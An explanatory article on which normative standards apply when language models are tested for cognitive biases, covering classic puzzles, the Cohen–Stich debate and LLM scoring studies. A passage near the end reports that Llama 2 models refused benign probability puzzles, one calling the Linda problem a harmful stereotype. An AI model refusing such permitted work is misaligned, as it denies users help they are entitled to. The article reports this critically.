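# Choosing the normative standard when testing language models for cognitive biases

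## How an answer to a bias test becomes a charge of irrationality

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a normative standard, which is a rule for how one ought to reason or judge. Psychologists have documented such biases in people since the early 1970s, mostly using short written puzzles. More recently, researchers have given the same puzzles to large language models and marked the answers against logic and probability theory. Some conclude from the errors that the models reason irrationally. This work is separate from the larger literature on social bias in language models, which concerns unfairness to groups of people.

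### Where the tests come from

The puzzles belong to the heuristics-and-biases programme in psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people estimate probabilities with a small number of mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which are generally useful but produce predictable errors under particular conditions. They compared these shortcuts to the way people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This usually works, because distant objects do look less sharp, but it leads people to overestimate distances when visibility is poor. One of the heuristics was representativeness: people judge how probable it is that a man is a librarian by how closely he resembles their idea of a librarian, and pay little attention to how few librarians there are.

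In this early work, biases served mainly as evidence for heuristics. Many different mental processes could produce the same judgement, so it was hard to prove that someone had used a given heuristic. But each heuristic ought to produce its own pattern of error, and a psychologist who found that pattern in the laboratory had some reason to think people used the heuristic. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes how researchers gradually came to study biases for their own sake, apart from the heuristics meant to explain them. A pattern of judgement then counted as a bias because it departed from a norm.

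Researchers on language models took over this normative definition. Thorstad quotes Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt, who tested code-writing models in 2022 and defined biases as "systematic patterns of deviation from rational judgment". Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng wrote in 2023 of "flawed human response patterns". People who allege cognitive bias in language models plainly mean a defect, and Thorstad accepts that meaning, although the word also has neutral senses. In statistics, a biased predictor is one that misses in a particular direction on average, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has often pointed out that such a predictor can be the better one to use. If a bias is a defect, then showing one requires showing both that an answer breaks a rule and that the rule is a genuine norm for the case in hand.

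### The Standard Picture

Samuels and Stich (2015), in *Irrationality*, observe that writers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition rarely set out a theory of rationality. On the most plausible reading, these writers assume what the philosopher Edward Stein (1996) called the Standard Picture, the view that reasoning rationally means following principles based on the rules of logic, probability theory and the like.

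The view is attractive because it supplies fairly precise standards and fits the common belief that logic and probability have a good deal to do with how we ought to think. Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, add that it makes the norms of reason universal, so that they apply to every possible reasoner. If so, a researcher can judge a language model by these norms without first arguing that they suit language models, though the researcher must still assume that the model is a reasoner.

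Sosis and Bishop (2013), in *Rationality*, divide rival theories of good reasoning into rule-based theories, such as the Standard Picture, and consequentialist theories, which define good reasoning as whatever tends to have good results, such as beliefs that are mostly true or mostly useful. A shortcut that breaks a rule of probability but nearly always gives a true answer is bad reasoning under a rule-based theory, but may well be good reasoning under a consequentialist one.

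Papers on language models often set the standard for rationality in a single sentence. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, cite Stein and count an agent as rational if it reasons by the rules of logic and probability. Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, name logic, probability theory and expected utility theory (the standard account of rational choice) as benchmarks for both human and machine decisions. They describe Gigerenzer's objections to treating those benchmarks as universal, but still mark their models against fixed correct answers.

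An experimental paper may have room for only one sentence on its standard of rationality, but the choice of standard is less settled than that sentence suggests. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed how AI researchers use the word "rational" in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found no unified definition. Some researchers meant reasoning by the laws of logic, others meant acting to get the best outcome, and others meant doing as well as limited time and computation allow.

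### From puzzle to verdict: the hospital problem

A bias test has six steps. A researcher poses a task, assumes an interpretation of it, and applies a norm to the task under that interpretation. From these the researcher derives an answer key, the response that will count as correct. The researcher then scores the answers against the key and infers irrationality from the errors.

The hospital problem is a good first case because its mathematics is simple and its answer key is correct. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, gave it to Stanford undergraduates who had no background in statistics. A town has two hospitals, the larger with about 45 births a day and the smaller with about 15. Roughly half of all babies are boys, but the exact share varies daily. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60 per cent of the babies born are boys. Which hospital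 records more such days, or do they record about the same number?

To go any further, the experimenters must assume that the question is about the expected number of such days, and that each birth is an independent event with an even chance of producing a boy. Most readers would make these assumptions without noticing, but this is the first place where a critic can object. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, themselves listed the way subjects interpret a question among the things that complicate the study of errors.

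Small changes to the wording of the hospital problem can change which answer is correct. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi told language models that hospital A has about 100 births a month and hospital B about 10, and asked about the probability that "once in a month" more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys. If the phrase refers to the month's total, the probability is about 17 per cent in B and less than 2 per cent in A. But if it means "on at least one day of the month", a day with a single birth, a boy, is enough, so the event is almost certain in both hospitals and the answer "equally big" is close to correct. That reading is strained, but a scorer who looks only at the chosen option cannot tell a subject who read the question this way from one who knows nothing about samples.

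The norm comes from sampling theory. Small samples tend to stray further from the average than large ones. If the chance of a boy is one half, the share of boys among *n* births has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.5/√*n*. That is about 13 percentage points for 15 births and 7.5 points for 45, so a day when more than 60 per cent of births are boys is much less unusual in the small hospital. Under the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of boys, the probability of at least 10 boys in 15 births is about 15 per cent, and that of at least 28 in 45 is about 7 per cent. Over a year, that is about 55 days for the smaller hospital and 25 for the larger.

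A critic would struggle to defend a different norm for this example, because the rule of probability and the practical consequences support the same answer. Anyone who bet on "about the same" would lose money once the hospitals' records were checked. The answer key therefore lists "the smaller hospital" as correct.

Not every answer key is this reliable. One item printed by Alsagheer and colleagues describes a group of 995 farmers and 5 doctors. A member of the group wears a stethoscope, knows medical terms extremely well and is described as "an expert in medicine". The model must say whether this person is more likely a doctor or a farmer, and the printed key is "farmer". The norm behind the item is Bayes' rule, which requires a reasoner to weigh the description against the size of each group. There are 199 farmers for every doctor, so "farmer" is right only if the description fits a doctor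 less than 199 times as often as it fits a farmer, which is hard to believe. A model that answers "doctor" has very probably followed Bayes' rule, but it is marked wrong.

Of the 50 students who answered the hospital question as given above, 10 chose the smaller hospital, 12 the larger, and 28 said "about the same". The better-known 1974 article prints the same question with different figures, 21, 21 and 53, which are the totals for two groups. The second group had answered a reversed version, about days with *less* than 60 per cent boys, for which the larger hospital is correct. So the 21 people who appear to have picked the right hospital include 11 who picked the wrong one for the version they were given. This scoring slip, in one of the most famous examples in the field, makes little difference, because the share of correct answers is close to a fifth either way. It has nothing to do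 with norms or with how the question is read.

In the last and largest step, Tversky and Kahneman concluded from these answers that the effect of sample size is "evidently not part of people's repertoire of intuitions". That is a claim about what people lack, but the data are only counts of the answers they ticked. Philosophers describe this gap with a distinction borrowed from linguistics between competence, the reasoning ability a subject has, and performance, what the subject produces on an occasion, when slips, fatigue and other obstacles interfere. Some psychologists did draw the strong conclusion about competence, including Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, who wrote in 1976 that people "lack the correct programs for many important judgmental tasks". Samuels and colleagues doubt that Kahneman and Tversky would have agreed, and the 1972 paper partly supports that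 doubt. In it, Kahneman and Tversky allowed that people can learn the rule about sample size, perhaps quite easily, and insisted only that people do not follow it when left to themselves. They also warned, in their 1982 paper, that not every answer that appears to contradict an accepted rule is an error of judgement. A year earlier, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had gone much further, arguing that no experiment could show people to be irrational in their competence.

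### How a language model produces an answer

When the subject is a language model, the last step also depends on what goes on between the question and the answer.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A separate procedure picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. In effect, a temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one.

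Suppose a model, about to name its choice in the hospital problem, gives "smaller" a probability of 60 per cent, "same" 30 and "larger" 10. At a temperature of 1, it will produce those answers at those rates over many runs. At 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 78, 20 and 2, and at 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure always picks the most likely token, so the model looks consistent. A tester who asks once at temperature zero will therefore record "smaller", while one who asks ten times at a higher setting may record all three answers, even though the model's underlying probabilities are the same. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi kept the default settings so that they could see this variation.

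A model's answer also depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given the hospital problem, it may continue with a solution, a second exam question, or the kind of mistake people make when discussing such puzzles online. Any of these could be a good prediction of what would come next on a real page. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one by training it further on examples of requests with suitable responses, and often on people's ratings of its answers. The tuned model treats the puzzle as a question to answer, but it does not necessarily follow the norms of logic and probability more closely. Itay Itzhak and colleagues, whose study Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite, found that such training can give a model biases that it had not shown before, or had shown more weakly.

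Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The model still predicts each token from the text before it, but that text now includes its working, so a correct calculation makes a correct answer much more likely. Writing out the reasoning also changes what the test measures. Kahneman and Tversky introduced most of their 1972 questions as a study of people's intuitions about chance, and chose questions that took two minutes at most. A model that writes out the binomial calculation before it answers the hospital question is closer to a student with pencil and paper, and its correct answer is little evidence about whether anything in it resembles an intuition about samples.

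Any such result raises two questions. The first is whether the standard is right for the task, which depends on whether the norm applies on a fair reading of the words and whether the answer key follows from it. People who defend human reasoners have pressed this question for decades, and it is the same whether a person or a model is answering. The second is whether the standard is right for this kind of subject. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that language models look irrational because researchers judge them by measures that differ from the goals of their training. Thorstad avoids this difficulty with what he calls a surrogate account, which counts a model's response as biased if the same response from a human would be. This leaves open whether a system that learned to continue text, and then to give answers that people rate highly, has any obligation to follow the rules of probability.

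## The dispute over whether experiments can show irrationality

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted 2008), L. Jonathan Cohen started from an apparent conflict between psychologists' findings and people's everyday competence. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida had written in 1975 that certain findings had "bleak implications for human rationality". Yet people could not drive cars unless they were fairly good at judging uncertain events, and the students who did badly in the experiments went on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. Cohen thought psychologists now risked underestimating people, much as earlier generations may have overestimated them.

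The contrast is suggestive but proves little, because someone can drive well and know nothing about sample sizes. Cohen's main argument did not depend on the contrast. He held that no experiment could show that normal adults lack the ability to reason properly.

### Cohen's argument from intuition

The philosopher Stephen Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, rejects this argument but sets it out clearly. It has five steps:

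1. The evidence for any norm of reasoning comes, in the end, from intuitions, which are people's immediate and untutored inclinations to judge that a particular inference is sound or unsound.
2. A normative theory is the simplest set of principles that accounts for most of these intuitions.
3. Psychologists who want to describe people's competence in reasoning must also look for the simplest principles that account for most of the same intuitions.
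4. The two theories therefore consist of the same principles.
5. So normal people have a competence that matches the norms, and their errors are failures of performance.

The mathematics of probability needs no support from anyone's intuitions, but it contains no advice about how to reason. For example, it is a theorem that two events together are never more probable than either one alone. Deriving what a person ought to believe from that theorem takes a further principle, and Samuels and colleagues show that such principles are hard to state. One candidate is that people ought to believe whatever follows from what they already believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected that someone who notices an unwelcome consequence of a belief may do better to give up the belief. There are also rival systems of logic and rival theories of probability, and no theorem settles which of them people should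 use. Cohen thought that only intuitions about particular cases could settle that question.

The method in the second step comes from Nelson Goodman, who described it in the 1950s, and John Rawls later named it reflective equilibrium. A person who finds that a general rule leads to an unacceptable inference changes the rule, or rejects the inference if the rule seems too secure to change. The rules and judgements that survive this process justify each other. For example, someone might think that small samples are no more likely than large ones to be lopsided. If asked whether four coin tosses or four hundred are more likely to come up all heads, that person will immediately see that the answer is four, and will probably drop the rule.

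Philosophers disagree about which judgements should go into this process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a mainstream view that admits only considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed and nothing is distorting their thinking. Cohen used untutored judgements, which matters for a theory of probability because psychologists had found such judgements about chance to be unreliable. He relied on the search for simple principles to guard against bad data, since a theory of reasoning can tolerate scattered intuitions that do not fit, as physicists tolerate gases that do not quite obey the ideal gas laws.

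The third step borrows from linguistics. Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers have an internal grammar, which is their competence, and that their judgements about sentences also depend on other factors, such as memory and attention. Samuels and colleagues give the example "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." The sentence is grammatical. It means that what he wanted cost a certain sum, and that what this sum would buy in Germany was amazing. Almost everyone rejects it on first reading, because clauses nested inside one another are hard to hold in short-term memory. A linguist would be wrong to treat those rejections as evidence about English grammar, and Cohen thought that psychologists were making a similar mistake about reasoning.

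The argument depends most on its fourth step. Cohen argued that if people had a different competence, their intuitions would be different too, and the norms would have to change to fit them. This is much more plausible for some norms than for others. If everyone firmly judged that small and large samples were equally likely to be lopsided, Cohen's method would count that as evidence against the rule of sampling theory, even though the hospitals' records would still confirm the rule.

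### Four ways to explain an error

Cohen accepted that people make many mistakes. He sorted the experiments into four kinds, none of which reflects badly on human competence.

Some experiments produce cognitive illusions, in which subjects have the right principle but something about the way the problem is presented keeps them from using it. Cohen put Wason's selection task, a puzzle about which cards one must turn over to test a rule, in this group. Other experiments test intelligence or education, and subjects fail because they have never learned some piece of mathematics or science. The hospital problem could belong in this second group, since Kahneman and Tversky themselves allowed that people might learn the rule about sample size quite easily.

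In the remaining cases, the experimenter is mistaken. The experimenter may misapply a suitable norm, as in the much later test item about the doctor and the 995 farmers, or may choose an unsuitable one. Cohen had an alternative to standard probability theory, a "Baconian" theory named after Francis Bacon, in which support for a hypothesis depends on how many relevant kinds of test it has passed. Someone who reasons this way will break the rules of the standard theory without being confused.

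A researcher can often check which of these explanations fits. If an error is an illusion, a clearer presentation should remove it, and if it comes from missing education, a short lesson should help. This makes Cohen's classification useful even to people who reject his argument. He also argued that one of the four explanations must be correct, and most of the controversy was about that claim.

### The replies in print

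Behavioral and Brain Sciences published Cohen's article in 1981 with 29 commentaries by psychologists, philosophers and statisticians. Kahneman compared Cohen's scheme to courtroom defences (temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment and judicial error), one of which will always get the accused acquitted. If every possible result is compatible with a rational competence, then the results don't support the claim that people have one. Cohen could accept this because his argument was about what norms are, but it means that his conclusion doesn't predict how well people will reason.

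Tversky titled his commentary "L. J. Cohen, Again". He and Kahneman had already argued with Cohen in another journal, *Cognition*, in 1979 and 1980, after Cohen asked whether the subjects of their experiments or the psychologists themselves had committed the fallacy.

Kahneman and Tversky gave a fuller answer in their 1982 paper on statistical intuitions. They separated errors of application, in which people accept a rule but fail to use it, from errors of comprehension, in which people do not see that the rule is valid. An experimenter can tell these apart by showing subjects the rule and asking whether they want to change their answers. Cohen could describe an error of application as a failure of performance. An error of comprehension is harder for him to explain, because the subject has had a chance to reflect and still does not accept the rule. He could attribute it to a lack of education,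 but he would then need a way to tell whether subjects lack the competence itself or just haven't been taught the rule.

Kahneman and Tversky also thought errors were worth studying because they reveal which principles of logic and statistics are counter-intuitive. If Cohen is right, a valid principle can conflict with a few intuitions but not with most of them.

The journal printed more commentaries in 1983. Glenn Shafer, who had developed an alternative to standard probability theory, put his objection in his title, "A theory of probability should tutor our intuitions". Christopher Jepson, David Krantz and Nisbett argued that inductive reasoning is better understood as a skill than as a competence in Chomsky's sense. People have skills to different degrees and can improve them. Cohen was still defending his position in 1987, six years after the original article, in *What are the foundations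 of normative theories about human reasoning?*

### Stich's objection: whose competence?

Stich attacked the fourth step most directly, using Cohen's own comparison with language. Linguists expect competence to vary. French and Korean speakers have very different internal grammars, while those of an Oxford don and a Shetland crofter differ less. Cohen nevertheless wrote as if everyone had the same competence in reasoning, and the only support Stich could find for this was a brief suggestion that the competence might be innate. Whether people differ in their reasoning competence is an empirical question that philosophical argument cannot settle in advance.

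Cohen's view has a problem if competence in reasoning varies and each competence yields its own normative theory, because someone then has to decide which theory is right. Such variation is harmless in linguistics, where nobody needs to decide whether French or Korean is correct.

One answer is relativism, which holds that each person's competence is right for that person. Stich finds this even less acceptable for reasoning than for ethics. If a person's rules of reasoning lead to a stupid inference, we conclude that something is wrong with the rules. Another answer is to let the majority decide, but there may be no majority, or the majority may be wrong. Stich's example is regression to the mean, which most people seem to overlook when they make predictions. Someone who scores extremely well on one test will usually score closer to the average on the next, because good luck probably contributed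 to the first result.

Stich also doubts that reflection would get rid of bad rules. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* (1988), he considers people who think that a seven becomes more likely each time a throw of two dice gives another total. With fair dice, the chance of a seven is one in six on every throw, whatever came before. Yet many people still accept the faulty principle after hearing it stated and having time to think about it, and some nineteenth-century logic textbooks endorsed versions of it. If passing Goodman's test of reflective equilibrium makes a rule justified, these people are justified in committing the gambler's fallacy.

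A defender can ask for a wider equilibrium, in which rules of inference must also fit a person's other beliefs, including those about philosophy and psychology. The gambler would then presumably have to explain how earlier throws affect later ones. This looks like an improvement, but it is very hard to establish what anyone would believe after checking their rules against all their other beliefs, so Stich gives the proposal little credit for being hard to refute.

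Cohen had two further answers, which Stich (1991) discusses in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*. One was that, in principle, anybody can teach anybody else the correct rules of inference. Stich thought this plainly false of, for example, people with severe dementia. Even if it were true of all healthy adults, it would not show that they already have the competence to reason correctly. Almost any child can learn French, but not every child already has a French speaker's competence.

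Cohen's other answer is more promising. People may reach different equilibria in ethics because they value different possible worlds, but there is only one actual world to know about. Stich suspected that Cohen was "on to something" and admitted that he did not know what to say about it. But this answer seems to help Cohen's opponents. If the world rules out the gambler's rule, then intuitions are not the only evidence for norms, and the evidence could count against the intuitions of a whole population.

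Stich and Cohen disagreed about whether experiments could show irrationality even in principle, but Stich agreed that it is hard in practice to show that a particular group of subjects has reasoned fallaciously. The subjects may have misunderstood the question, brought in extra premises, or had a lapse of attention, memory or motivation.

### Experts as the court of appeal

In place of Cohen's account, Stich proposed that people judge reasoning by the considered standards of experts, an idea he had developed with Nisbett in 1980. A rule is justified if it would survive reflective equilibrium among the people we regard as experts in the relevant kind of reasoning. This explains why sensible people who find regression to the mean counter-intuitive start to distrust their intuition once they learn that statisticians accept the principle. It also makes the psychologists' results less alarming,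 because untrained people do badly at statistics for the same reason that they do badly at physics, and teaching can help with both.

The proposal describes fairly well what researchers do when they write an answer key. Keith Stanovich and Richard West later looked for similar guidance in the answers of more able reasoners. But the proposal has an obvious weakness as a theory of what justifies a norm. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1983) objected that it faces much the same difficulties Stich and Nisbett had raised against other accounts. One such difficulty is the logic textbooks, whose writers were presumably experts in their day. By 1988 Stich had lost confidence in the idea.

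Experts also disagree, as Gigerenzer did with Kahneman and Tversky over whether probabilities apply to single events. Where they agree, as on the hospital problem, a researcher can point to a method that anyone can check against hospital records. Their agreement is then good evidence that the norm is correct, though it doesn't make the norm correct.

### Dennett's argument from belief

Daniel Dennett gave a different reason for thinking that experiments could not reveal irrational reasoning. As Stich presents the argument, when we describe a person, an animal or a machine as having beliefs, we treat it as an intentional system, which believes what it ought to believe given its senses, needs and history, and acts sensibly on those beliefs. If someone contradicts himself, we can doubt that he means what he says, or take him at his word and credit him with irrational beliefs, but Dennett thought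 that neither description was stable. Since inference is a process that produces beliefs, a system too irrational to have beliefs cannot make inferences, including irrational ones.

The way people interpret one another gives the argument some support. The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that when a speaker's words are blatantly inconsistent in translation, the most likely explanation is that the translation is bad. For example, someone who seems to say that it is raining and not raining probably means that it is drizzling.

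Stich replies that we routinely describe people as having inconsistent beliefs, and do so easily. Some of Wason's subjects agreed that a card they had chosen not to inspect made the rule false, yet still insisted that they had not needed to see it. Their position is muddled, but it is clear what they think. Stich suggests that when we attribute beliefs, we assume only that the other person is similar to us in relevant ways. We can describe errors that we can imagine making ourselves, and we fail only when the errors are too strange. This explains Quine's observation just as well as Dennett's theory does.

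In *Rationality and Charity* (1983), Paul Thagard and Nisbett similarly argued that it can be legitimate to translate what someone says as contradictory or absurd, and that researchers may have good grounds for interpreting behaviour as irrational. Interpretation requires some charity, which is a good reason to check how subjects understood a question. But a student who thinks that both hospitals will record about the same number of days evidently has a belief about hospitals, and it is false.

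### The argument from natural selection

Dennett also hinted that evolution guarantees rationality, and Stich turned the hints into an explicit argument. True beliefs generally help an animal survive, so natural selection favours ways of reasoning that generally produce them. Such ways of reasoning are rational. Humans are the result of a very long process of selection, so they must reason rationally.

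Stich cites John Garcia's experiments on rats as evidence against the claim that selection favours truth. Garcia's group gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided the flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came up to 12 hours after the meal. The rats behaved as if they believed that anything with that taste would make them ill, but they did not learn to avoid the cage or food pellets of a particular size.

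In the laboratory this conclusion is false, because the radiation caused the illness. It may often be false in the wild as well, if most of the illnesses that set off the reaction come from infections unrelated to unusual food. Stich had no figures on this and did not need any, since his point was that selection could favour the reaction even if the conclusion were usually false. Suppose that eating a poisonous food again harms a rat a hundred times as much as passing up a harmless one. The rat is then better off avoiding the food whenever the chance that it is poisonous is above about 1 per cent, so the reaction could benefit rats even if they were wrong 98 times in 100.

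The other premise, that a generally accurate way of reasoning is rational, fails when an animal uses that reasoning in the wrong setting. One species of toad learns from a single encounter to avoid a noxious millipede, but if an experimenter rolls airgun pellets past it, it swallows them until it is full. Its rule for choosing food works well in its normal surroundings. Stich admits that it is unclear what would count as rational for a toad, so he adds a human case. People tend to expect causes to resemble their effects, and to think that great events must have great causes. That may have served hunter-gatherers well enough, but it is a poor way to look for the causes of cancer.

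Someone could defend the conclusion that people reason rationally by defining rational reasoning as whatever natural selection favours. The conclusion would then be true by definition, but it would no longer contradict what psychologists claim from their experiments, which is that people break the rules of logic and probability. People could have evolved to break those rules.

### Describing reasoning without grading it

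Thirty years after Cohen's article, the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans, one of the original commentators, argued in the same journal that their field should give up the question. In *Subtracting "Ought" from "Is"* (2011), they criticised what they called normativism, the idea that human thinking reflects some formal system of norms and that psychologists should judge it by that system. Wason never doubted that logic was the right standard, so when people failed his logical puzzles, he concluded that they were irrational. After Cohen, other researchers began to doubt that standard and soon had several candidate norms for the same task.

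This creates a problem of arbitration, because logicians and statisticians can supply many norms and psychologists have no obvious way to choose among them. According to Elqayam and Evans, researchers often choose the norm that best fits what people do, and then conclude that people are rational. These researchers are inferring how people ought to reason from how they do reason, as Cohen had done openly. Elqayam and Evans wanted psychologists to describe how people think without judging whether they think correctly. They made an exception for applied work, since helping a compulsive gambler, for example, requires some idea of what better thinking would be.

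Critics answered that basic research cannot be separated so neatly from applied research. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1983 that some people would rather bet on two events both happening than on just one of them happening, for the same prize. These people have accepted a worse bet, whether or not the experiment was meant to help anyone. A psychologist who reports the choice without calling it a mistake leaves out something they would probably want to know.

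Crupi and Girotto (2014) defended a role for norms. They argue that a diagnosis of irrationality rests on four premises, the first being that some formal theory has normative force. Experimenters must also translate the story and the subjects' responses, which are usually in ordinary language, into the terms of that theory before they can show a conflict. A critic can challenge each premise separately. When Cohen suggested that subjects had understood a question differently, he gave psychologists a new hypothesis to test. They might never have looked for it if nobody had called the original answers wrong.

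Elqayam and Evans have a good case against choosing a norm after seeing the answers, but this does not imply that every norm is equally open to dispute.

### The same arguments applied to a language model

These writers all wrote about people and other animals, so any application to language models is an inference from what they said. Cohen's defence does not automatically carry over to models. It works, if it works at all, because the norms and the theory of competence both come from human intuitions. A theory of a model's competence would have to come from the model's outputs instead, so it might not match the norms, and we could find that a model has a defective competence without paradox.

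Models learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, which makes some resemblance to people likely but does not restore the guarantee. Human writing records people's performance, including the slips that Cohen wanted to set aside. A model that learned to reproduce human answers perfectly would learn these slips too, so a writer's lapse of attention could become a stable part of how the model answers.

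Researchers could also build norms for models from the models' own judgements, but this approach faces Stich's objection to relativism. If a model consistently endorsed the gambler's fallacy, the fallacy would be correct reasoning for that model, and nobody who had to rely on its advice would accept that.

Part of Cohen's position still applies to language models. An experimenter can misapply a norm or choose an unsuitable one whether the subject is a person or a model, so critics can still object to a model's score on either ground. Stich's appeal to experts also carries over easily, because the standard it uses doesn't depend on the intuitions of whoever gave the answer.

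Dennett's argument has more force for language models than for people. He meant his account of belief to cover machines, and it implies that a model with systematically irrational answers has no coherent beliefs about the matter in question. Many people would accept this about a language model, though it is hard to accept about a Stanford student. They could then call the model unreliable, like a faulty calculator, without calling it irrational. If Stich is right that we attribute beliefs to what resembles us, calling a model irrational will seem most natural when it makes the mistakes people make. Thorstad's surrogate account avoids the issue because it uses human biases as its standard.

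The evolutionary argument also has a rough counterpart for language models, which is that training guarantees good reasoning because it keeps the changes that make a model better at predicting text or earning high ratings. The example of Garcia's rats suggests why those changes need not improve reasoning. Repeating a common mistake is sometimes the best prediction, and raters may prefer a confident wrong answer to an awkward correct one.

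Researchers could follow Elqayam and Evans and only record how a model's answers change with the wording of a puzzle. That may be enough for someone who wants to understand how models work. But many people read these tests to decide whether they can trust a model with a medical or financial question, and even Elqayam and Evans allow that an applied purpose like this requires a standard.

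## How studies score language models, and what to make of answers that vary

After choosing a standard, a researcher has to turn a model's replies into a score. A reply may be a single word or a page of working, may change when the question is asked again, and may not contain an answer. How a study handles these cases can determine which model is rated more rational.

### Marking each answer twice

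Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, judged whether each answer was correct and whether a person might have given it, an idea later studies copied. They gave GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, 12 short puzzles, including the hospital problem, and set the temperature to zero so that each puzzle produced one fixed answer. They counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake. Some puzzles offered only the correct answer and the popular wrong one, which would have made every possible reply human-like. Binz and Schulz therefore added a third option to these puzzles that people would be unlikely to choose.

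GPT-3 got six of the 12 puzzles right, and all 12 of its answers counted as human-like. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because if every puzzle had three options and two of them counted as human-like, random guessing would give eight human-like answers on average. On Wason's card puzzle, one of the 12, GPT-3 picked the two correct cards. Most people don't, but the answer counted as human-like because it was correct.

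Binz and Schulz doubted that GPT-3 could pass for a human subject, because its training text probably included these famous puzzles or similar ones. Its answers to slightly altered puzzles supported this doubt. In one puzzle, a bat costs a dollar more than a ball, and many people wrongly answer that the ball costs 10 cents. When Binz and Schulz changed the wording so that the bat cost a dollar more than "the bat", which makes no sense, GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. In another puzzle, 15 per cent of a city's cabs are blue and 85 per cent are green. When asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20 per cent.

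They therefore added experiments newly generated by a program, including more than 13,000 choices between gambles, on which GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. The two kinds of test sometimes gave conflicting results. On the bat-and-ball question and two others like it, GPT-3 gave the wrong answer that people tend to give when they don't stop to think. But in a game that rewarded planning two steps ahead, its choices were consistent with planning.

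### Seven models and 840 answers

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi adopted the double marking and applied it to seven models in August and September 2023. Developers have since replaced all seven, so the scores are out of date, but they clearly show how much depends on the marking. The test used 12 tasks, nine in a classic form and three in a facilitated version, a rewording that people solve more often. Each model answered each task ten times, each time in a new conversation, for a total of 120 answers per model.

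The scheme scores both the final answer and the reasoning written around it. A right answer counts as human-like only if the reasoning is sound. A wrong answer counts as human-like only if it shows the bias that psychologists designed the task to reveal. Other wrong answers are not human-like, including those where the reasoning was sound but the final answer did not match it. Google's Bard gave one such answer when asked which letters a postal worker must turn over to check a rule about stamps. It explained correctly why letters 3 and 4 both needed turning, then answered "Letter 4".

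The table gives the results as percentages of each model's 120 answers.

| Model | Right, sound reasoning | Right, faulty reasoning | Wrong, studied human bias | Wrong, other error | Wrong, sound reasoning | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2 | 4.2 | 21.7 | 40.8 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 11.7 | 4.2 | 14.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Bard | 35.8 | 23.3 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 | 55.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
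| Llama 2 7b | 2.5 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 13b | 5.0 | 19.2 | 3.3 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 70b | 15.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 5.0 | 41.7 |

Converted back into counts, the table shows 419 wrong answers, only 80 of which match a studied bias. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi concluded that the models were irrational, but not in the way people are. Results from the facilitated versions also supported this conclusion. Only one of the three, a question about an HIV test, helped the models, with the exception of the Llama models. The classic wordings may have been easier for models because they had appeared in training text. The models' replies included the names of only two of the puzzles, the Monty Hall problem and, in Bard's case, the Linda problem. This is weak evidence either way, since training text can include a puzzle even if the model's reply doesn't name it.

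### One comparison under several rules

The ranking of Llama 2 7b, the smallest model in the study, and Llama 2 70b, the largest of the same family, depends on the scoring method. When only the final answer counts, the 7b model scores 21.7 per cent (26 answers) and the 70b model 20.0 per cent (24 answers), a difference too small to mean much. When a right answer also needs sound reasoning behind it, the 7b model scores only 2.5 per cent (3 answers) and the 70b model 15.0 per cent (18 answers).

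The large model also declined to answer 50 times out of 120. Counting a refusal as a failure is a scoring choice. If we leave refusals out, the large model scores higher on final answers too, with 24 of 70 correct (about 34 per cent) against 26 of 119 (about 22 per cent) for the small model.

Each of these counts is useful. The count of right final answers is enough for someone who will read only the last line of a reply. Judging whether a model reasons by the rules of logic and probability requires checking its working as well, because 23 of the small model's 26 right answers came with reasoning that did not support them. Several tasks offered only two or three options, so a model could often be right by luck.

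Refusals are harder to interpret. The Linda problem describes a woman and asks how likely various statements about her are. Llama's 70b model replied that the question contained harmful gender stereotypes, which is unhelpful but breaks no rule of probability. The reply probably resulted from an instruction to avoid unethical or biased content, which Meta placed by default before the user's prompt. The same instruction made the two smaller Llama models refuse most tasks, so Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi removed it for them. They could not do this for the 70b model, which had no visible instruction to remove but responded as if it had one. They therefore tested the three models under different conditions, and the comparison between them partly measures how Meta tried to prevent offensive replies.

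### Human-like by definition

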